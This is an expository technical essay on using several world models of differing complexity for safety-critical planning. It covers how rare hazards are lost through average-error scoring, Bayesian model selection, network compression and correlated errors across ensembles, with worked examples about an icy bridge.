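# Keeping several world models of differing complexity for safety-critical decisions

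## What a world model is, and why rare dangers are hard to model

A world model predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. A driving system can use one to estimate where the car will be two seconds after it brakes, and a robot can use one to estimate whether a cup will tip before the gripper touches it. The idea dates back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and try out actions on those models (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*). Jürgen Schmidhuber later gave a machine controller a separate module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

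Researchers still disagree about how broadly to use the term "world model". *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) identifies a narrow use, in which a world model predicts the next state and the reward, and a broad use that includes general-purpose simulators. For decisions that can injure someone, the definition in *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful because it includes harm among the things to predict.

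At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which for a car would include position, speed and the grip of the road. The agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and produces a safety cost $c_t$, which is zero when nothing bad happens and grows with the harm. An agent rarely observes the whole state, so it works from an estimate $z_t$ that it builds from its past observations and actions. Leaving out a few further outputs, such as the reward and the next observation, the world model is the distribution

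$$p_\theta(z_{t+1}, c_t \mid z_t, a_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Without the cost term the model can still predict motion, but some other component must then decide which motions count as harm.

### Comparing actions by rollout

A planner starts from a list of candidate action sequences. For each one it feeds the first action into the world model, takes the predicted next state, feeds that back in with the second action, and carries on for $H$ steps. This is a rollout. The planner then scores each sequence, for example by

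$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \left(r_{t+k} - \lambda\, c_{t+k}\right)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward for getting on with the task and $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts. It picks the sequence with the highest score, usually carries out only the first part, and plans again from the next observation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that this takes both an accurate ranking of the candidates and replanning fast enough that the observations have not gone stale.

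Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a planner of this sort for *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). Their world model generates a short video for each candidate path. The planner scores each path by taking a weighted average of time margin, progress and comfort, then multiplying it by a safety term between 0 and 1 that falls when the video contains a collision. Because of this multiplication, fast progress cannot make up for a crash. But if the video fails to show a crash that would really happen, the safety term stays at 1 and the planner may choose the dangerous path.

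A world model can also help train a policy (a rule that maps situations straight to actions) or test a finished one. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also describes robots in which the prediction stays inside the policy and never appears separately. Keeping several models is easiest to reason about when a planner consults them while making a decision.

### From one equation to a generated video

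The simplest world model worth using may be a single physics equation. A car braking from speed $v$ on a road with friction coefficient $\mu$ travels $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$ before it stops, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second, that is about 16 metres on dry asphalt ($\mu = 0.7$) and about 115 metres on ice ($\mu = 0.1$). A planner can call this equation in the same place as a learned model to answer the same query, although many surveys reserve the term "world model" for models that are at least partly learned.

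A learned latent model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learns how each action changes that list. PlaNet and the Dreamer series are the standard examples. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns only what it uses in its search, without reconstructing the board. Such models predict future states quickly, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that an engineer cannot easily check what information the latent state has kept.

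Video-generating models predict the future as images. One current example is Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, which builds worlds that a user can walk through and change by typing. Google DeepMind reports that objects and details drift over time, interaction lasts only a few minutes, and scenes with several independent agents remain difficult. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) illustrates the drift with a visitor who turns a corner, comes back, and finds an extra tower on a castle.

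A detailed simulator computes forces, contacts or air flow from physical equations and engineering data. Its builders can usually say where the equations stop being valid, whereas the limits of a learned model depend on its data and how far it generalises from them. Some models combine the two approaches. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model in which a conventional physics simulator handles contacts and depth, and a neural network only draws the camera image.

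### Parameters, detail and computing cost

People call a model "complex" because it has many parameters, represents a lot of detail, or needs a lot of computing. These properties often go together, but a model can have one without the others.

The equations of air flow have few adjustable constants, yet solving them on a fine grid can occupy a supercomputer for hours. A finer grid adds detail and requires more computing, but the physics stays the same. Going from one degree of latitude and longitude to a quarter of a degree means sixteen times as many cells. The four interactive models in NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 release each have 16 billion parameters and generate video by removing noise in repeated passes through the network. According to O'Shei, NVIDIA trained them to finish in four passes, and fewer passes mean less computing with the same number of parameters. Waymo (2026) also reports a variant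 of its driving simulator that needs far less computing and remains highly realistic, though it gives no figures.

Fidelity is how closely and in how much detail a model reproduces the real system. Higher fidelity usually requires more computation. Fidelity can also vary between aspects of the same system. For example, a street video can show every reflection in a puddle and still get the grip of the tyres wrong.

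### Detailed models that leave out the hazard

A hazard is a situation in which some available action leads to serious harm. The Wisconsin study gives the clearest recent measurement of how often detailed models miss one. Ordinary driving datasets contain almost no crashes, and the risky moments they do contain nearly always end safely. The researchers started two established video models, Vista and GEM, half a second before impact in 100 dashcam scenes that all ended in a collision, and gave each model the car's true path. Vista generated the collision in 9 scenes and GEM in 12. In most of the others, the car left the path it had been given, often by slowing or stopping, or the gap to the other vehicle never closed.

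A third model, which the researchers had trained on real accident videos as well as routine driving, generated the collision in 86 scenes. It had an advantage because the test scenes came from the same accident collection as its training videos. On accident-free clips from that collection, it produced a false collision in 8% of cases, against 2% for Vista, so it had not simply learned to predict crashes everywhere. It also did better than Vista outside its training data, in six trials with a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of a van. The planner chose to brake at every decision point during the crossing when it used the new model, and at 30% of them when it used Vista. Before the crossing began, the new model did slightly worse, with the planner choosing to brake too early in 10% of cases.

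Data missing from a system's own records can come from elsewhere, which is an argument for broad training. Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general model trained on a huge range of videos, and shows it generating tornadoes and an elephant on the road. This is progress on coverage, but engineers can prompt for such scenes. A model that generates an elephant when prompted may still fail to predict a collision without a prompt describing it.

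A simple model can still help against danger. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a latent model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Existing safety filters that relied on the model let the car hit an obstacle. An equation for the same car that allowed any speed from 1 to 1.5 times normal would have included the collision among its possible outcomes. It would also have included many outcomes that never happen, and a car whose planner guards against all of them may hardly move. Cao and Bansal face the same problem in their own method, which widens the set of predicted states when the model has been wrong. If the set is too wide, it includes physically meaningless states and causes needless caution.

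### Chance and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it.

Suppose a car approaches a bridge that has a 1 in 10 probability of being icy. The car skids in one of five crossings when the bridge is icy and never when it is dry, so the probability of a skid is $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. A second bridge is always dry, but a random gust makes the car skid in 2% of crossings. The risk for a single crossing is the same on both bridges, but the sensible actions differ, because a temperature sensor or a gentle test of the brakes can reveal ice, while no check beforehand can predict the gust. The difference also matters for a fleet, because if the first bridge is icy, every car that crosses it that morning meets the same ice.

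The variance of the outcome $y$ splits along the same line. With $m$ standing for the possible accounts of the world, here "icy" and "dry",

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_m[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid m)] + \mathrm{Var}_m(\mathbb{E}[y \mid m]).$$

If $y$ is 1 for a skid and 0 otherwise, the variance of $y$ for the icy bridge is $0.0196 = 0.0160 + 0.0036$. The first term is due to chance and the second is epistemic. For the gusty bridge, the whole 0.0196 is due to chance. The second term measures how far the accounts differ in what they predict, so engineers estimate it by comparing several models. A single model fitted only to dry, windless bridges may give a skid probability near zero with high confidence.

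### Why average error hides rare events

Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error on recorded data. Take a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 steps. Model A predicts positions to within 0.10 metres on ordinary steps and misses by 2 metres in the hazard, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. Its average error is

$$0.9999 \times 0.10 + 0.0001 \times 2 \approx 0.1002 \text{ metres}.$$

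Model B predicts the hazard as accurately as everything else, but its error is 0.11 metres throughout, so A scores better. Squaring the errors before averaging gives large misses more weight, but after taking the square root, A's figure rises only to about 0.102, still below B's. Model selection, which keeps the best scorer and discards the rest, therefore discards the only model that represents the danger. If steps are independent, there is also a 37% chance that a test set of 10,000 contains no example of the hazard.

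Training on squared error also pulls a model's predictions towards the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average never occurs. Say a pedestrian stays at the kerb nine times out of ten and otherwise walks 2 metres into the lane. If the model must give a single position, the one with the lowest expected squared error is 0.2 metres from the kerb, where the pedestrian never ends up. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that AI weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes absent from their training data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) trace part of that weakness to models that forecast an average. They tested four AI systems that each issue dozens of possible forecasts, and for record heat and cold over land in 2022 these beat a leading physics-based system at almost every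 lead time. For wind, the advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. So a learned model can do well on events beyond its past data, provided it keeps unlikely futures instead of averaging them away.

Scoring models only on disasters would be a poor solution, because a perfect forecast of the average would score badly on cases picked for turning out extreme, while a model that always predicted disaster would score very well. Van Velthoven and colleagues keep every case and count the part of the error that lies beyond the record, so false alarms also worsen a model's score.

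Planning makes the problem worse because a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it tends to find cases where the model is too optimistic. An error that is rare in the recorded data may be common among the plans a system chooses. Driving benchmarks give little help here. *HanoiWorld* (2026) observes that they have traditionally emphasised average error on non-critical behaviour, which may not reflect accident risk.

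### Enough for the task, too little for safety

Wang, Zhang and colleagues separate task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. A model is sufficient for the task if it keeps the information the agent needs to predict reward, and sufficient for safety if it keeps the information the agent needs to tell a safe action from a harmful one. For example, a warehouse robot's latent state might record the distance to the shelf and the free floor space, which are enough to predict arrival time, but omit that the floor is wet. The model would then predict the same reward on a wet floor as on a dry one, even though the robot's stopping distance differs.

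They also propose a test of whether an error matters. For one situation and one set of plans, an engineer writes down what a reference model implies for safety, such as which plans are feasible and which is safest, then does the same with an altered model. The test gives 1 if the two lists differ anywhere and 0 if they match. A blurred wall typically gives 0, while a pedestrian two metres out of place may well give 1. The test is more useful than an average, but it depends on the reference model and also gives 0 if both models omit the same hazard.

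Even a model that passes is not enough on its own. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that operating assumptions, causal dependencies and safety limits are often missing from the model altogether. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that, besides being plausible, a prediction should respond correctly to the agent's actions and measurably improve its decisions.

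### The practical question

An engineer may have a braking equation, a latent model and a full simulator available for the same decision. The driving results above compare single models, so they do not show whether the system should keep only the best-scoring model or a mixed set, meaning several world models that differ in structure or complexity. Most experiments with several models use same-architecture ensembles, which are copies of one kind of learned model that differ only in random initialization or data sample. Copies trained on the same crash-free recordings can all fail to predict the same crash.

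The engineer first has to decide whether one model is enough. If it is not, the next steps are to choose which models to keep, weight them, and set a rule for turning their predictions into one action. Computing limits then determine how to divide the planning between models that need little computation and models that need a lot. The running system needs a way to turn disagreement between the models into a warning, and a prepared response to that warning. It also needs testing and upkeep for as long as it is in use.

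## Deciding whether one model is enough

Choosing a model by average error can lead people to discard one that represents a rare danger. Statisticians also use criteria that penalise complexity, and these can have the same effect, because such a model is often more complex than the others. It needs an extra rule for a situation they ignore.

### Two models of a bridge

Suppose a delivery firm's cars cross a bridge every day, and its engineers have two world models that predict skids. Model S, the simple one, gives a skid chance of 1 in 100,000 for every crossing. Model D, the detailed one, gives the same chance except when a car crosses fast in below-freezing temperatures, where it gives 1 in 20. The firm has recorded ten such crossings, and no car skidded.

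A simplicity prior favours models with short descriptions. It halves a model's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write the model down. D needs six more bits than S to state its temperature and speed conditions and its second skid rate, so the prior odds of D against S are $2^{-6}$, or 1:64. If D is right, the chance of ten clean crossings is $0.95^{10}$, about 0.60. If S is right, it is almost 1. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of these likelihoods gives

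$$\frac{P(D \mid \text{record})}{P(S \mid \text{record})} = \frac{1}{64} \times \frac{0.95^{10}}{0.99999^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{107}.$$

D's posterior weight, the probability it has after this update, is 0.93%.

D's weight is low almost entirely because of its prior. With equal priors, D would still have a weight of 37% after the ten clean crossings, because that result is more likely than not even if D is right. The two models agree on every other kind of crossing, so even a million dry crossings would not change the odds between them.

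### The price of a parameter

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, penalises complexity without anyone having to count bits. For a model with $k$ adjustable parameters and a record of $n$ observations,

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L},$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the probability of the data under the model when its parameters take their best-fitting values. The engineer computes the figure for each candidate and keeps the model with the lowest. If two models start out equally probable, the one whose BIC is higher by $\Delta$ ends up roughly $e^{\Delta/2}$ times less probable.

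Suppose the firm has recorded 10,000 crossings, and D's skid rate on ice is a parameter to be fitted. No car skidded, so the extra parameter hardly improves the fit. D's BIC is higher by $\ln 10{,}000$, about 9.2, which makes D about 100 times less probable than S. All 10,000 crossings add to the penalty, although only ten of them carry any information about ice. The best-fitting skid rate after ten icy crossings without a skid is also zero, so the fitted version of D would no longer predict the danger even if the engineers kept it. D can give 1 in 20 only if that figure comes from outside the record, for example from tyre tests.

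BIC approximates a fuller Bayesian calculation in which the penalty arises without anyone adding it. For a model with one parameter, *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) writes the probability of the data as the best achievable fit multiplied by an Occam factor,

$$W = \frac{\delta x}{\Delta x},$$

where $\delta x$ is the width of the range of values that fit the data and $\Delta x$ is the width of the range allowed beforehand. If D allowed any skid rate on ice from 0 to 1 with equal probability, the chance of ten clean crossings would be $\int_0^1 (1-q)^{10}\,dq = 1/11$. D would then be eleven times less probable than S even with equal priors.

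This is a fair way to judge evidence, since a model that could have matched almost any record deserves less credit for matching this one. But the calculation has no term for the harm caused by dropping a model. When Raftery (1995) recommended BIC to sociologists in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin objected that nobody can select a model fit for a particular purpose without considering that purpose.

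### Occam's window

A team can also keep every model that comes reasonably close to the best. *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models* (Madigan and Raftery, 1991) introduced Occam's window for this purpose. The method drops any model more than $C$ times less probable than the most probable one. The paper used $C = 20$, by analogy with the 5% threshold in significance tests. This equals a BIC gap of $2\ln 20$, or about 6, the cutoff used in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Ensemble-Based Estimates of Solvation Free Energies* (2016).

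At 1:107, D falls well outside the window, so the procedure deletes it. D was already outside before the first car crossed, because its prior odds were 1:64. With equal priors, it would have taken 59 clean fast crossings below freezing to remove D.

Madigan and Raftery defend the cutoff by arguing that scientists discard theories that predict much worse than their rivals. That defence does not apply to D, which falls below the cutoff mainly because it takes longer to write down. Its predictions have reduced its weight by a factor of only 0.60.

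They also let $C$ depend on the context, and mention a proposed value of 1,000 for forensic evidence in criminal cases. With that value, D would stay in the window until the record contained 54 clean fast crossings below freezing. A larger $C$ may still not be enough to keep D, because another rule in the method removes a model if a simpler special case of it is more probable. S is D without the ice rule, so the method would remove D as soon as S became more probable. An engineer who wants to use the window on hazards has to raise $C$ and switch off this rule.

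Discarded models can also matter collectively. Madigan and Raftery cite a regression problem with 4,096 possible models in which it took hundreds to account for 90% of the posterior probability. They accept losing the discarded models' combined probability because each of those models has been individually discredited. That is a weak reason in a safety decision if many of those models include the same danger.

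### When the better model comes from behind

The ranking of two models can change as data accumulate. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2018), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call one form of this the catch-up phenomenon. They had two simple models predict the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, one using only the previous character and the other using the previous two. They scored each model in bits, adding $-\log_2 p$ for every character to which it had given probability $p$, so a lower total is better.

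The two-character model has many more probabilities to learn, and it fell about 40,000 bits behind over the first 100,000 characters. After that it predicted better, but its total score didn't catch up until about character 310,000. Selecting the model with the better total score would therefore have meant using the worse predictor for about 210,000 characters. Model averaging, which weights each model's predictions by its posterior probability, had the same problem because those weights also depend on the total score. Van Erven and colleagues correct this by giving prior probability to sequences of models, such as "the first model up to character 100,000, then the second". The combined forecast can then switch soon after the better predictor changes.

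When a hazard is rare, D may not overtake S until the accident happens. D starts six bits behind S, and the ten clean crossings put it another 0.74 bits behind. The first skid on ice would gain it about 12.3 bits, because D's probability for that event is 5,000 times that of S. The odds would then be about 47:1 in D's favour. A system that waits for D to have the better total score would therefore switch to it only after the skid. Switching sooner cannot help here, since no earlier observation favours D.

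A system that has deleted D cannot make even this late correction unless it can restore the model. *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) describes a method that can bring back dropped models. The method assumes that the useful models at each moment closely resemble those of the moment before. This is plausible for the economic forecasts it was built for, but may not hold on an icy bridge, where conditions can change suddenly.

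### False confidence after selection

A team that picks one model tends to treat the model's structure as known. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, points out that this amounts to giving the chosen structure a prior probability of 1 and every other structure 0. He reports a simulation study that tried 114 ways of building a regression model on data in which the outcome was unrelated to all the predictors. A valid procedure should have given an average p-value of 0.5. Every strategy that used either of two standard methods to search for the best variables gave an average below 0.01, which would wrongly suggest strong evidence of a relationship.

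Draper's main example is a forecast of oil prices. In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten economic models under twelve scenarios, and their report focused on one they considered a plausible middle case. Averaging the ten models under that scenario gives a 1986 price of about $39, with 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. One of the other eleven scenarios closely resembled what happened. By then, governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on such forecasts.

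The group had ten models of different construction, a mixed set in the sense used here, and still missed. All ten took their inputs from the same scenario. Keeping several models protects against a danger only if at least one of them can represent that danger with the inputs it receives.

### Shrinking the detailed model

Shrinking the most detailed model until it runs fast enough to use alone usually preserves its average score. However, experiments from 2026 indicate that the smaller model often performs worse on rare cases, by an amount that depends on the shrinking method. A team can prune the network, which sets many weights to zero, or quantise it, which stores numbers with fewer bits. It can also distil the network by training a small one to imitate it.

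*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration that compressing an image classifier can affect some classes much more than others. Pruning half the weights lowered overall ImageNet accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes shifted significantly relative to the average, and the losses were larger than the gains. Pruning 90% of the weights affected 637 classes. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers did less damage, affecting 119 classes in the most aggressive version.

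Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested four pruning methods on chest X-rays and skin images. In the X-ray collection, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With every method, performance generally fell earlier and further on rarer conditions, but the average did not show this. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network stores common diseases redundantly and rare ones in a few connections, which pruning can easily remove.

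Language models show a similar pattern. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the internal signals of several models to four bits. At the best settings, perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on factual questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%. Facts that none of the other tested models knew were six to eight times as likely to disappear as facts that all the others knew.

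Low precision can also do harm during training. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small language models on invented biographies, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. A model trained with 4-bit arithmetic needed 1.32 times as many exposures to learn a fact as one trained with 16-bit arithmetic, although their average losses differed by only 0.5%. When the biographies were a small part of ordinary web text, it needed 1.52 times as many, and the losses differed by 2%. The differences in loss were small because the biographies were weighted toward people who appeared often. The people fell into nine equal groups, each appearing twice as often as the one before, so the most frequent group supplied half of all the text that stated a fact.

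*QuantiBias* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect such losses. Suppose behaviour $k$ leaves a signal of strength $\lambda_k$ in the weights, and rarely trained behaviours leave weaker signals. The best possible code for a given storage limit then loses an amount

$$D_k = \min(\theta, \lambda_k)$$

from each behaviour, where $\theta$ rises as storage shrinks. A strong signal loses only $\theta$, but a signal weaker than $\theta$ disappears completely. The argument depends on the assumption that rare training means a weak signal.

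Some of the damage from pruning is avoidable. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned 80% of the weights in a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types. A score that counts all types equally fell from 0.542 to 0.271, and performance on 17 types got materially worse. Most of the loss came from pruning every layer by the same fraction, which left the first layer with only 38 of its 192 weights. When Biswas left that layer intact and pruned the rest as before, the score fell by only 0.013.

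What a model loses also depends on how it is shrunk. Chen and Li (2026), in *Preserving rare-item recall under a storage budget*, compared recommendation systems limited to the same amount of storage. On a large set of film ratings, a version with few dimensions and full numerical precision kept 94.6% of the original's ranking quality but only 25.3% of its ability to find relevant films outside the most popular fifth. Keeping all 300 dimensions but storing them at four-bit precision preserved 95–103% of that ability across seven tests. Distilled models kept 56–102%.

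None of the networks in these experiments is a world model, so the results apply to world models only by analogy. They still support the cautious practice of reducing numerical precision before removing parts of the network, and of testing the compressed model separately on hazards. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) proposes that anyone who releases a distilled model should also publish a statement of what the model lost and why the loss is acceptable. Compression cannot preserve knowledge of a hazard that the detailed model never learned.

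### The case for one model

The choice between one model and several is less sharp than it looks. If a system averages S and D with weights $w_S$ and $w_D$, its forecast is

$$p(y) = w_S\,p_S(y) + w_D\,p_D(y),$$

which is a single probability distribution and therefore a single, larger model. Anyone who accepts this mixture has accepted that one model can hold both possibilities. It is then natural to build that model directly, with parts designed to fit together.

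Gelman prefers to do this by continuous model expansion, which turns the choice between models into an adjustable quantity inside one model. For the bridge, the engineers could treat the skid rate on ice as unknown and give it a prior with a mean of 1 in 20, such as a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. The forecast chance of a skid after $n$ clean crossings is then $1/(20+n)$, which is 1 in 30 after the ten in the record and would be 1 in 200 after 180. The estimate falls gradually, with no cutoff at which the model drops the risk altogether.

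Gelman also objects on technical grounds to averaging separate models, because the weights can depend on arbitrary choices. If an engineer makes the allowed range of a vaguely known parameter ten times wider, the Occam factor reduces the model's posterior weight against the others about tenfold, even though its predictions after fitting may hardly change. He accepts averaging where continuous expansion is not feasible, provided the weights come from estimated predictive performance.

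The practical gain from using several models can be small. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, warn that relying on a single selected model leads to riskier decisions than people think, and they report better predictions from averaging in their examples. In a printed comment on their tutorial, Draper showed that the improvement could be modest. In a study of liver patients, the death rate in the group that averaging marked as high-risk was 81% (± 5 points), against 75% (± 6) for a standard selection method. On body-fat data, a single model with all 13 available predictors did better than every selection method tried, though no better than averaging. This full model's nominal 90% intervals covered 86% of new cases, and 89% when Draper simulated ten times as much data.

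A second model also takes effort to maintain and test after every update, and computing power to run. The same effort might improve the first model more. The Wisconsin driving study is good evidence for this, since its large gain in predicted collisions came from training one model on better data. A poor extra model can also do harm. According to the 2016 work on solvation energies, many bad models with low weights can together worsen a combined forecast.

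These are strong reasons to improve or expand one model whenever the engineers know what it lacks. But Draper calculates that even a sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes has a space of possible models with more than 1,000 dimensions, so no single model can include every alternative. Someone must choose what to add, and the engineers who built S could add ice only after thinking of temperature. A braking equation and a video generator share no parameter that could turn one smoothly into the other, so a mixed set is the practical way to keep both.

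### A test for one model

One model is enough for a decision if every plausible model leads to the same action. A model counts as plausible here if it has a credible mechanism and the data have not contradicted it. Requiring a high posterior weight would be too strict, because it would exclude D. On a July afternoon, S and D lead to the same action on the bridge, so the car can run S alone. On a freezing night, S implies driving at normal speed, while D implies slowing down. Raftery noted the same problem in social research, where several models can look reasonable on the same data and still lead to different conclusions.

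If the recommended actions differ, the engineer looks at the stakes. Suppose slowing down removes the risk of a skid and causes only a short delay. With S alone, slowing is worthwhile only if a skid is at least 100,000 times as bad as the delay. Keeping D at its weight of 0.93% lowers this threshold to about 2,100. A scraped wheel is probably below both thresholds, so deleting D would not change the decision. If the harm falls between them, the car slows only if D is kept. Above 100,000, it slows either way.

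When the stakes are high enough to matter, the remaining consideration is how many examples of the dangerous situation the record contains, not how many observations it has in total. Ten ice crossings without a skid are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a skid rate as high as 26%. It would take 59 such crossings to rule out D's rate of 1 in 20, and about 300,000 to show that the rate on ice is as low as S's 1 in 100,000. If there are enough relevant cases, the engineer can keep only the model that fits them better. But when there are only ten, a serious injury is possible and the two models recommend different speeds, the firm should keep D or build its ice rule into S.

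## Choosing which models to keep

Model D is worth keeping alongside S because it predicts a high chance of a skid in the one situation where S predicts almost none. A third model that made the same predictions as S about ice would add no safety, even if it predicted ordinary crossings better than either. An extra model is useful if it predicts hazards that the other models miss, and its average score does not measure this.

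Suppose the current set misses a share $\beta$ of all hazards, and a candidate model misses a share $q$ of those same cases. The enlarged set then misses

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\, q.$$

A hazard counts as caught here if at least one model predicts it. The decision rule determines whether one warning should change the action. A candidate model with an excellent overall record can still have $q$ close to 1.

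### How a shared gap limits the set

Take three learned models that each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same hazard in $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of cases. Now suppose that no training data contain 5% of the hazards, so all three models miss those. Each model misses a further 5% for reasons of its own, which is 5.3% of the remaining 95%. The joint miss rate is

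$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.0501,$$

about 50 times the figure for independent misses. This is a common-mode failure, an error that several models make together because they share data, assumptions or design. Ten models with the same gap would still miss 5%.

With only two of these models, the joint miss rate is 5.3%, and adding the third lowers it by about a quarter of a percentage point. A crude physical model would be a much better addition if its misses were unrelated to those of the other two. It would lower the joint miss rate to 2.1%, even though it misses 40% of hazards, four times as many as the third learned model.

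Engineers often judge how varied a set of models is by the correlation between each pair's errors. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that these correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three models each miss 10% of hazards and the errors of every pair have zero correlation, so any two models miss the same hazard 1% of the time. The rate at which all three miss the same hazard can still be anything from 0%, if the third model always catches what the other two miss, to 1%, if it never does. An engineer therefore has to count joint misses across all the models directly.

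### The N-version experiment

Software engineers tested the assumption of independent failures in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students, working separately at two universities, write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a well-tested reference program.

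The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more versions would have failed together in about 126 cases if failures were independent. They actually did so in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight versions failed at once. Programmers working separately had made the same mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. Four had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when numerical precision is limited, and more than one programmer had forgotten that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

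Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the programming process had been casual, the acceptance test too short and the problem too small to allow real variety. They pointed to their own study of six versions, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that they found no evidence that the rival study had tested for this. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reported that experiment, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

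A stricter process might still remove more of the shared faults, as the critics argued, but they had no measurements to show it. Knight and Leveson had not claimed that voting was useless. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for a vote among three, which is about 18 times lower. If three versions with that average rate had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about 0.0000015 of the time, so the actual failure rate was about 27 times as high as it would have been with independent failures.

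*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Many programs used the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them, and the mistake appeared across different agents and languages.

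Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original failures came from one bad program, which the other two in a group could usually outvote. But some groups still failed in 419 cases, because a majority of their programs shared a fault.

### Restarts, resampling and new data

The easiest way to get another learned model is to train the same network again from a different random start, which produces a same-architecture ensemble. *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* (2026), which studies learned models of chaotic systems, describes the ideal case, where the errors of $N$ models are independent and average zero, so the error of their mean forecast shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Averaging does not reduce an error that every copy shares.

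*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had language models make rough numerical estimates. Across four data sets, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Once the model's average error on each question in the same run was subtracted, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Within a run, a model's answers to a question therefore varied independently around a wrong value.

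Another method trains each copy on a random resample of the same records. If each resample draws as many examples as the original contains, with repeats allowed, a hazard that appears only once in the records will be missing from the training data of about 37% of the copies. Resampling cannot add hazards that the records don't contain.

Data from a new source can help, as the accident videos did for the Wisconsin driving model. Adding such data to every model usually makes more sense than reserving them for one, unless training on accidents makes a model worse at something else, such as by causing false alarms.

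### Different architectures

Adding a model with a new architecture or from a new supplier seems likely to increase variety. The largest test of this comes from current language models, because developers have built many different ones from overlapping data. The evidence is indirect, since it concerns the errors of language models rather than those of world models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the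 same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Chen measured joint failure in a later group of 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but joint failure was more common than predicted, which agrees with the calculation above.

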